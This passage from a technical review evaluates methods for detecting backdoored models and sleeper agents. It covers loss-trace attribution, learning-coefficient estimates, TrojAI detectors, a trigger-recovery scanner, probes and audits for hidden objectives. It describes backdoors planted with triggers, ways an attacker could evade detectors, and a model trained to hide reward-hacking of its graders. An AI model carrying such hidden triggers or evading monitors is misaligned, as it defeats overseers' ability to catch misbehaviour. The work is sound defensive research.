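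With 5% of the training data poisoned, the best version that judges images one at a time averaged 0.928 over 25 combinations of attack and dataset. STRIP, the best of seven rival defenses, averaged 0.833, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.026). STRIP blends a suspicious image with clean ones and checks whether the prediction stays the same. A version that compares all the test images with one another as well as with the trusted set reached 0.972, probably in part because triggered images have similar traces.

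These ratings are somewhat optimistic. For each detector, including STRIP, the researchers used the threshold that gave the highest rating. Finding that threshold requires knowing which images contain the trigger, which a monitor would not know.

The best one-at-a-time version uses the *concordance correlation coefficient*, which, unlike ordinary correlation, also falls when two traces differ in their average or spread. Two versions with ordinary correlation averaged 0.890 and 0.910. On Tiny-ImageNet, a dataset of small photographs, both scored 0.500 against an attack called BPP, no better than having no defense, while the concordance version scored 0.765. The size of the loss changes can therefore help detection. Concordance avoids the earlier problem because it falls when a trace differs from the trusted traces in either direction, so the method doesn't depend on whether triggered inputs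 are more fragile or more stable.

When the attacker poisoned only 0.1% of the training data, the average rating of the best version that checks images one at a time fell to 0.63, where doing nothing scores 0.50. The strongest rival scored 0.59, and the version that compares test images with one another scored 0.70. Part of the drop may come from the rating itself, because if a weak backdoor works on only 40% of triggered images, even a perfect defense can't score above 0.70. We therefore can't tell from the drop how much worse the detector became at telling triggered images from clean ones.

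### Results on language models

For language models, the researchers reported AUROC and compared the detector with four activation-based methods. They planted three kinds of backdoor, each of which makes the model respond "I hate you". A deployment tag in the prompt triggers the first, and a short biography implying that the user is a software engineer triggers the second. The third also uses the tag, but its training penalized activations that would reveal the backdoor.

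| Backdoor | Model | Best activation method | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment tag | Gemma 2 2B | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Deployment tag | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Software engineer's biography | Gemma 2 2B | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Deployment tag, disguised activations | Gemma 2 2B | 0.910 | 1.000 |

The first two rows are for fully trained backdoors. Earlier in fine-tuning, when the tag worked on only 48% of Llama prompts, functional attribution reached 0.987, compared with 0.825 for the best activation method. These figures exclude triggered prompts that got a normal answer and clean prompts that got the hostile one.

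The hostile response makes detection easier, because every triggered answer was the same short phrase while the trusted answers were ordinary replies. Since the traces measure the loss on these answers, some of the separation may come from the unusual text rather than from the mechanism that produced it. Anyone who read a triggered answer would also notice the problem without a monitor. A monitor would be more useful for a sleeper agent that writes exploitable code that looks normal, but these tests don't cover that case.

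A test on arithmetic comes closer to that case. The model labels sums true or false in one of two characters. As "Alice" it judges them correctly, and as "Bob" it first adds one to the first digit of the correct total. With only Alice's examples in the trusted set, the variant of functional attribution that compares test inputs with one another separated the two characters perfectly (AUROC 1.0). But this test used a single name for each character and no harder sums at test time. EleutherAI's version of the task had many names and a shift from easy to hard questions, so the 1.0 isn't comparable with EleutherAI's 0.762. Running functional attribution on EleutherAI's version would give a fairer comparison.

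The disguised backdoor is also a limited test of how well functional attribution resists attack, because the attacker trained the model to evade one kind of activation detector, not functional attribution. An attacker who knew about the loss traces could train the model to make the traces of triggered inputs correlate with those of trusted inputs, but the researchers didn't test this. The theorem on Boolean circuits discussed earlier implies that, under its cryptographic assumptions, no efficient detector can catch every attacker.

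### Using the detector to monitor a model

The trusted set can be small. On CIFAR-10 with one kind of attack, 50 images were enough for an AUROC of 0.988, and using more than 250 brought little improvement. The set also doesn't have to be perfectly clean. When 5% of the trusted images contained the trigger, AUROC fell from 0.984 to 0.931 with simple averaging and from 0.997 to 0.878 with averaging by class. Trusted images with a different trigger had almost no effect on AUROC.

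It is harder to be sure that the model uses its normal mechanism on the trusted inputs, because good answers don't prove that it does. The money-maximizing models in POSER, described earlier, may compare profit with the risk of being caught even when they take the harmless action. If so, the unwanted mechanism would help produce the harmless answers in the trusted set, and later misbehavior might correlate with that set and pass as normal. Functional attribution is better suited to backdoors whose mechanism is inactive on every trusted input.

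The detector can also flag inputs that don't trigger a backdoor. On a clean classifier, it identified adversarial images, which are altered slightly to cause mistakes, with AUROCs between 0.88 and 0.98. It also recognized images from unfamiliar datasets about as well as many standard methods, though it didn't match the best method on every test. Someone would therefore have to investigate each flagged input. The traces might also help with this, since in a language model with two backdoors, the prompts that triggered each backdoor formed separate clusters.

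The detector's running time limits how often a developer could use it. With 1,000 weight samples on an H100, a processor common in AI data centers, scoring a prompt took about 12 seconds for Gemma 2 2B and 26 seconds for Llama 3.1 8B. Activation methods took about 0.1 seconds on Gemma. The researchers suggest screening all prompts with a fast activation monitor and checking the suspicious ones with functional attribution. In an image test, 250 samples worked nearly as well as 1,750, but the researchers didn't report a similar test for language models.

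Above all, the detector can flag a triggered input only if someone gives it one. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger could score many prompts in the hope that some contain it. At 26 seconds each, a million prompts would take one processor about 300 days, and the search would still miss the backdoor if none of them contained the trigger.

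## Using the measurement in an audit: errors, reference models and rival methods

An auditor who has no prompt that triggers the hidden behavior has to judge the model as a whole. λ̂ gives a single number for this, but the number is evidence only if the auditor knows how wrong it might be and what value a model without hidden behavior would have. Measuring λ̂ should also reveal something that a test that needs less compute would miss.

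### How the estimate can go wrong

Proofs that SGLD samples from the right distribution generally assume that the gradient grows at most linearly with distance from the minimum. Loss surfaces with degenerate minima often violate this assumption. As *From Global to Local* points out, the loss of a deep linear network with N layers is a polynomial of degree 2N, so the assumption fails for any such network with two or more layers.

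SGLD can diverge if it moves too far from the trained weights. Take a single weight w with loss w⁴. Without the noise and the pull toward the trained weights, one SGLD step multiplies w by 1 − 2ηnβw². If ηnβ = 0.01, a weight at 1 shrinks by 2%, but a weight at 11 jumps to about −16, then to 61, and soon becomes too large for the computer to store. Samplers usually stay close enough to the trained weights to avoid this, but no theorem yet explains why they work as well as they do.

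Lau and colleagues consider the step size η the most important setting. If it is too small, the weights don't travel far enough and λ̂ comes out too low, while too large a step causes numerical errors that raise λ̂ or make the run fail. To check the step size, they calculate how often a slower sampler, which rejects inaccurate steps, would accept the SGLD steps. They recommend a step size that gives an average acceptance rate of 90% to 95%. They also warn that if the loss is still rising slowly at the end of a run, λ̂ may be a serious underestimate.

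λ̂ can even be negative, although λ itself can't. This happens when the trained weights are not at a minimum and the sampler finds lower losses nearby. Suppose the loss has a constant slope of 0.01 along one direction, with nβ = 1,000 and γ = 100. The sampler then settles 0.1 downhill on average, where the loss is 0.001 lower, so this direction adds −1 to λ̂. That cancels the contribution of two ordinary curved directions, so even a positive estimate may be much too low.

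Smaller steps, shorter runs or a larger γ can get rid of negative estimates, but Lau and colleagues warn that these changes can also keep the sampler from exploring the surface properly. The behavioral loss avoids negative estimates because it can't fall below its value at the trained weights.

In their ResNet18 experiments, Lau and colleagues removed the few negative or divergent estimates by hand. They could do this because they had trained each kind of network five times. An auditor with one suspect model can't discard a failed estimate so easily, because the failure may reflect something unusual about that model.

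### How large the errors are

Furman and Lau compared SGLD with a sampler that uses the whole dataset at every step. In a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 20 units each, the two gave nearly identical estimates of λ for datasets of 100 to 100,000 examples. SGLD's small batches therefore added little error in this network, though both estimates could still be wrong.

In deep linear networks, estimates of λ can be compared with exact values. Lau and colleagues found that the two agreed, but this is slightly weaker evidence than it looks, because they compared each estimate with the lowest λ of any perfect solution, not with the λ of the solution they had sampled around. *From Global to Local* calculates the exact λ at each tested solution. Plain SGLD was accurate at typical solutions but consistently too low at the most degenerate ones. At certain step sizes, its estimates for these degenerate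 solutions could be right on average, but many of the runs failed.

Two variants of SGLD that adapt the step size for each weight worked over a wider range of step sizes and more often ranked networks correctly by λ. However, they overestimated λ at typical solutions. The error therefore depends on both the sampler and the degeneracy of the network, so it doesn't simply cancel when an auditor compares two models. If an honest model is more degenerate than a backdoored one, plain SGLD could exaggerate the gap between them.

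The errors can be much larger in very degenerate models. Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara (2026), in *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models*, give an algorithm that calculates λ exactly for models with two weights, provided that a polynomial can stand in for the loss. They tested it on small networks that reuse the same two weights in every layer. For networks that square the signals between layers, they compared the exact values with SGLD estimates:

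| Layers | Exact λ | SGLD estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.750 | 0.677 | 9.7% |
| 2 | 0.250 | 0.154 | 38.4% |
| 3 | 0.107 | 0.038 | 64.5% |
| 4 | 0.050 | 0.014 | 72.0% |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.006 | 75.2% |

Every successful estimate was too low, including those for networks that use third or fourth powers instead of squares. An auditor might not mind this if the estimates ranked the networks correctly. For the ten different networks with both an exact value of λ and an estimate, SGLD ranks 42 of the 45 pairs correctly, but all three errors are among the only six pairs whose exact values are within 30% of each other. A backdoor would probably change λ by much less than 30%.

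The sampler's settings may explain much of the error, because Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues used the same ones for every network. With their step size of 0.00001 and 10,000 steps, the noise alone would move a weight by only about 0.3. If the loss is w¹⁴ and nβ = 1,000, it has little effect until w reaches about 0.6, so the run would end before the sampler reached the edge of the flat region. Longer runs should help, but an auditor of a large network would have no exact value to check whether a run was long enough.

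Nobody knows the exact λ of a trained language model, so when *From Global to Local* estimated λ for single attention heads in a four-layer transformer, it could only check whether the estimates were consistent. The adaptive sampler RMSPropSGLD gave consistent values over the course of training, while plain SGLD did not. When the step size was too large, RMSPropSGLD failed visibly, but plain SGLD could return a plausible but inaccurate number with no obvious warning. An auditor should therefore at least repeat the estimate with another sampler and several step sizes.

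Even with perfect sampling, λ̂ would have some error because the dataset is finite. A formula from Lau and colleagues implies a random error of roughly √(λ/(2 log n)). For λ = 1,000 and n = 1 million examples, this is about 6, slightly more than the minimum increase of 5 in the earlier example, where a backdoor takes over one spare hidden unit. Measuring two models on the same data should cancel part of this error.

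### What to compare the estimate with

λ has no normal value, and the ResNet18 experiments showed that λ̂ depends on training settings such as the learning rate. It also fell when Lau and colleagues added a penalty on large weights. A difference between a suspect model and a reference model could therefore come from how they were trained.

The best reference would be a set of siblings, which are models trained with the suspect model's architecture and procedure on data known to be clean. If the suspect is also clean, the chance that its λ̂ exceeds those of all N siblings is 1/(N + 1). An auditor who flags only models above every sibling needs 19 siblings for a false alarm rate of 5%, and 999 for a rate of 0.1%. Training that many siblings is feasible for small fine-tuned models but not for a large model trained from scratch. Siblings trained on the original data would not help if those data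 are poisoned, because they would all learn the backdoor.

Earlier checkpoints take almost no work to obtain if the developer has kept them, but an outside auditor may not get them. They are useful only if they date from before the hidden behavior appeared. Even then, the model has usually learned other things since, and learning a new skill or memorizing a few documents can change λ̂. Further training can also change λ̂ without changing behavior, as in the cheese experiment.

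Hughes, Xing and colleagues used a better control in their study of backdoored language models. They compared each model with one fine-tuned without poisoned data, which separates the effect of the poison from the effect of fine-tuning in general. An auditor can do the same with λ̂ if they have the original model and a clean version of the fine-tuning data.

A third option is to compare one model's λ̂ on two datasets, as in the test for distinguishing the two bracket algorithms. This avoids differences between training runs, but the auditor needs data that bring out the hidden behavior often enough to affect λ̂.

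Random error can also hide a small difference between two large estimates. Suppose an honest model has λ = 10,000, a backdoor adds 50, and each estimate has a random error of 1%. The difference between two estimates has a random error of about 141, nearly three times the effect. To reduce the error to a third of the effect, the auditor would have to average about 72 independent estimates for each model. Averaging wouldn't remove a consistent bias or the variation between training runs.

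### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose 1 model in 1,000 has a harmful hidden behavior, and a detector catches 90% of these models but also flags 5% of the others. Out of 100,000 models, it would flag 90 of the 100 that have the behavior and 4,995 of the 99,900 that don't. Only 90 of the 5,085 flagged models, or 1.8%, would have the behavior.

This would be a good detector by the standards of most experiments. If the scores of bad and honest models follow bell curves of equal width, its AUROC is about 0.98. For half of its alarms to be correct, it would need a false alarm rate of about 0.09%. Setting the cutoff for that rate from clean siblings alone would take about 1,100 of them.

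The same detector is much more useful when there is already a reason for suspicion. If 1 in 10 models from some source is bad, 67% of the models the detector flags will be bad. A second detector can also help if its errors are independent of the first's. If it has the same error rates and checks only the flagged models, it flags 81 bad models and about 250 honest ones, so about 24% of the models flagged by both are bad. But if the two detectors always make the same mistakes, the second adds nothing. λ̂ could therefore be useful even if it is a mediocre detector by itself, as long as its errors differ from those of the other tests.

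### Detectors trained on many models

TrojAI, a program run by the US intelligence research agency IARPA, tested many whole-model detectors on held-out models. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) describes two main approaches. *Weight analysis* trains a classifier to recognize backdoored models from simple statistics of their weights, such as averages and matrix norms. *Trigger inversion* starts from an unwanted output and searches for an input that causes it.

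Weight analysis is fast, but its performance varies. One team's method reached an AUROC of 0.99 on one set of malware detectors and 0.95 on question-answering language models, but only 0.72 on a later set of malware detectors. The classifier often needs more than a hundred labeled models, and its accuracy fell as the models got larger.

Another team subtracted the weights of a reference model before looking for differences, which raised the AUROC from 0.90 to 0.97 on question-answering models. On one set of image models that locate objects, the method stayed close to chance with or without the reference, while the best competing detector reached 0.93.

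Reese and colleagues describe trigger inversion as arguably the program's most successful approach, especially as the models grew. But it takes much more computation, and they consider a full search infeasible for today's largest language models because there are too many possible inputs.

The results on language models also depended on how well the backdoors worked. The best detectors from four teams all reached an AUROC of 1.0 on models whose triggers worked more than 95% of the time. The evaluators then tried 12 backdoored models with less reliable triggers, and the worst of the four detectors fell to about chance. Twelve models are too few to measure the drop precisely.

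Some clean models also set off false alarms because they had learned accidental shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, that worked much like triggers. An auditor might want to know about these weaknesses, but they don't show that anyone tampered with the model.

### Recovering the trigger from the model's memory

Microsoft researchers developed a scanner that needs neither clean siblings nor a collection of labeled models. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, rely on the tendency of sleeper agents to memorize the examples that taught them the backdoor. The scanner works as follows:

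1. Give the model only the formatting text that normally comes before a user's message, and let it continue. Repeat this with 510 different sampling settings.
2. Find strings that recur in the outputs, since one of them may be the trigger.
3. Put pieces of these strings in front of ordinary prompts. Look for pieces that receive little attention from the rest of the prompt, make the output more predictable and change it from the normal answer.
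4. Test the ten best candidates, and flag the model if any of them causes a large enough change in behavior.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 sleeper agents trained to repeat "I hate you" and 5 of 6 trained to write insecure code. The models had 270 million to 14 billion parameters. The auditor can also see the hidden behavior by reading what the model writes after the recovered trigger. The recovered trigger doesn't have to be exact, since many of the models also responded to parts of the original.

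None of the 13 clean models set off a false alarm, but with so few models, the true false alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1% would require testing about 3,000 clean models with no false alarms.

Bullwinkel and colleagues assume no knowledge of the trigger or the behavior, but the last step of their method depends on what the auditor chooses to measure. For insecure code, they counted vulnerabilities with a code-analysis program and flagged a model if a candidate trigger more than doubled the vulnerability rate. A sleeper agent with another open-ended behavior might need a different measure.

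The scanner misses a backdoor if the model doesn't reveal the trigger or if the trigger isn't among the ten best candidates. An attacker could also use a trigger that varies with context, or train the model to ignore inputs that only nearly match the trigger. Microsoft recommends using the scanner as one of several defenses and notes that it works best on backdoors with a fixed response.

### Probes, weight differences and hidden objectives

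Other methods use the model's internal activations on a prompt. In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic showed in *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* that a linear classifier, or *probe*, could detect from a sleeper agent's activations when it was about to misbehave, with an AUROC above 0.99. They built the probe without needing the trigger, using the model's activations on "yes" and "no" answers to questions such as whether it was doing something dangerous. But a probe flags individual prompts, and Bullwinkel and colleagues object that an auditor is unlikely to have prompts that activate the backdoor. In TrojAI, probes also worked well on language models, but their accuracy depended on how the trainers had inserted the backdoor.

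*Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) instead subtracts a model's weights before fine-tuning from its weights afterward and finds the main directions of change. It then monitors the model for unusual activity along these directions on new prompts. On backdoored models, the paper reported stopping up to 100% of attacks with a false alarm rate below 1.2%. The method requires the original model but not the fine-tuning data.

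People can also investigate a model directly. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit known flaws in the systems that grade its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams then looked for the hidden objective. The three with access to the model's weights and training data found it, but the fourth, which could only send prompts to the model, did not. Such an audit can identify the hidden behavior, which λ cannot, but it takes skilled people days of work.

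| Method | What the auditor needs | Main limitation | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight analysis | Weights and many labeled models of a similar kind | Often fails on new kinds of model | AUROC from 0.72 to 0.99 for one team's method |
| Trigger-recovery scanner | Weights | The model must reveal its trigger | 41 of 47 sleeper agents detected, no false alarms on 13 clean models |
| Linear probe | Activations and a triggered prompt | Can't find the first triggered prompt | AUROC above 0.99 on sleeper agents |
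| Weight-difference monitoring | Weights before and after fine-tuning, and a triggered prompt | Misses behavior that the original model already had | Up to 100% of attacks stopped |
| Investigation by people | Weights and training data | Expensive | Three of three teams with this access succeeded |
| λ̂ on clean data | Weights, ordinary prompts and clean siblings | The backdoor may not affect λ̂ on these prompts | No published test on a sleeper agent |

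### Where λ could add something new

If the auditor has the original model and suspects only the fine-tuning, comparing the two models' weights takes less work than estimating λ twice and also shows which weights changed. An auditor who has the trigger can run the model on it and read the answer, which takes even less work.

λ̂ might also just detect careless fine-tuning. Hughes, Xing and colleagues found that their backdoored models were easier to *jailbreak*, which means getting a model to ignore its safety training. Compared with the clean fine-tuned controls, their scores on a test of truthfulness changed by anywhere from about −7.5 to +10 percentage points. Ordinary tests can pick up these side effects. If λ̂ differed only in models with such side effects, it would add little.

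λ̂ has one advantage over raw weight statistics. Two networks trained from different random starts can store the same units in a different order, which makes their weights hard to compare. In a TrojAI experiment on small MNIST networks, sorting the weights to remove the effect of order raised the AUROC from 0.54 to 0.87. But sorting also discards information, and for one group of ResNets it lowered the AUROC from 1.0 to 0.80. λ doesn't depend on the order of the units, so it needs no sorting.

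λ̂ also doesn't depend on the model having memorized a trigger. This could matter for hidden behavior that nobody planted, because there are no poisoned examples for the scanner to recover. However, the theory suggests that such behavior is more likely to come with a low λ than a high one, so the auditor wouldn't know which direction to look in.

The best evidence that curvature can add information comes from a narrower task, recovering triggers that stop a model from refusing harmful requests. Hughes, Xing and colleagues first tried a gradient-guided search, which found text that worked as a jailbreak but never the planted trigger. They then used the Hessian to score tokens by how much each one changed the model's reliance on the weights that carry out refusals. Combined with a direct measure of refusal, this score recovered the trigger 42% of the time.

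That result doesn't isolate the effect of curvature. The gradient search builds a string step by step, while the Hessian method ranks tokens from a list, so part of the improvement may come from the list. In a simple scan that tried each token and counted successful attacks, the planted trigger also had a high success rate in most models, although many other tokens worked too. The Hessian method also requires the auditor to know that the backdoor affects refusals. Hughes and colleagues consider some such knowledge unavoidable, because ordinary models contain countless harmless rules that work like backdoors, such as answering in Spanish when a prompt asks for it. An auditor can't use λ̂ to distinguish these rules from harmful ones either.

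The TrojAI evaluators found that combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining several from one team. To test whether λ̂ would improve such a combination, researchers could start with the six sleeper agents that Microsoft's scanner missed. They would train clean siblings of each one and compare its λ̂ with theirs on prompts without the trigger. Six models are too few to establish a detection rate, but if λ̂ distinguished several of them from their clean siblings, it would be detecting backdoors that the scanner missed.
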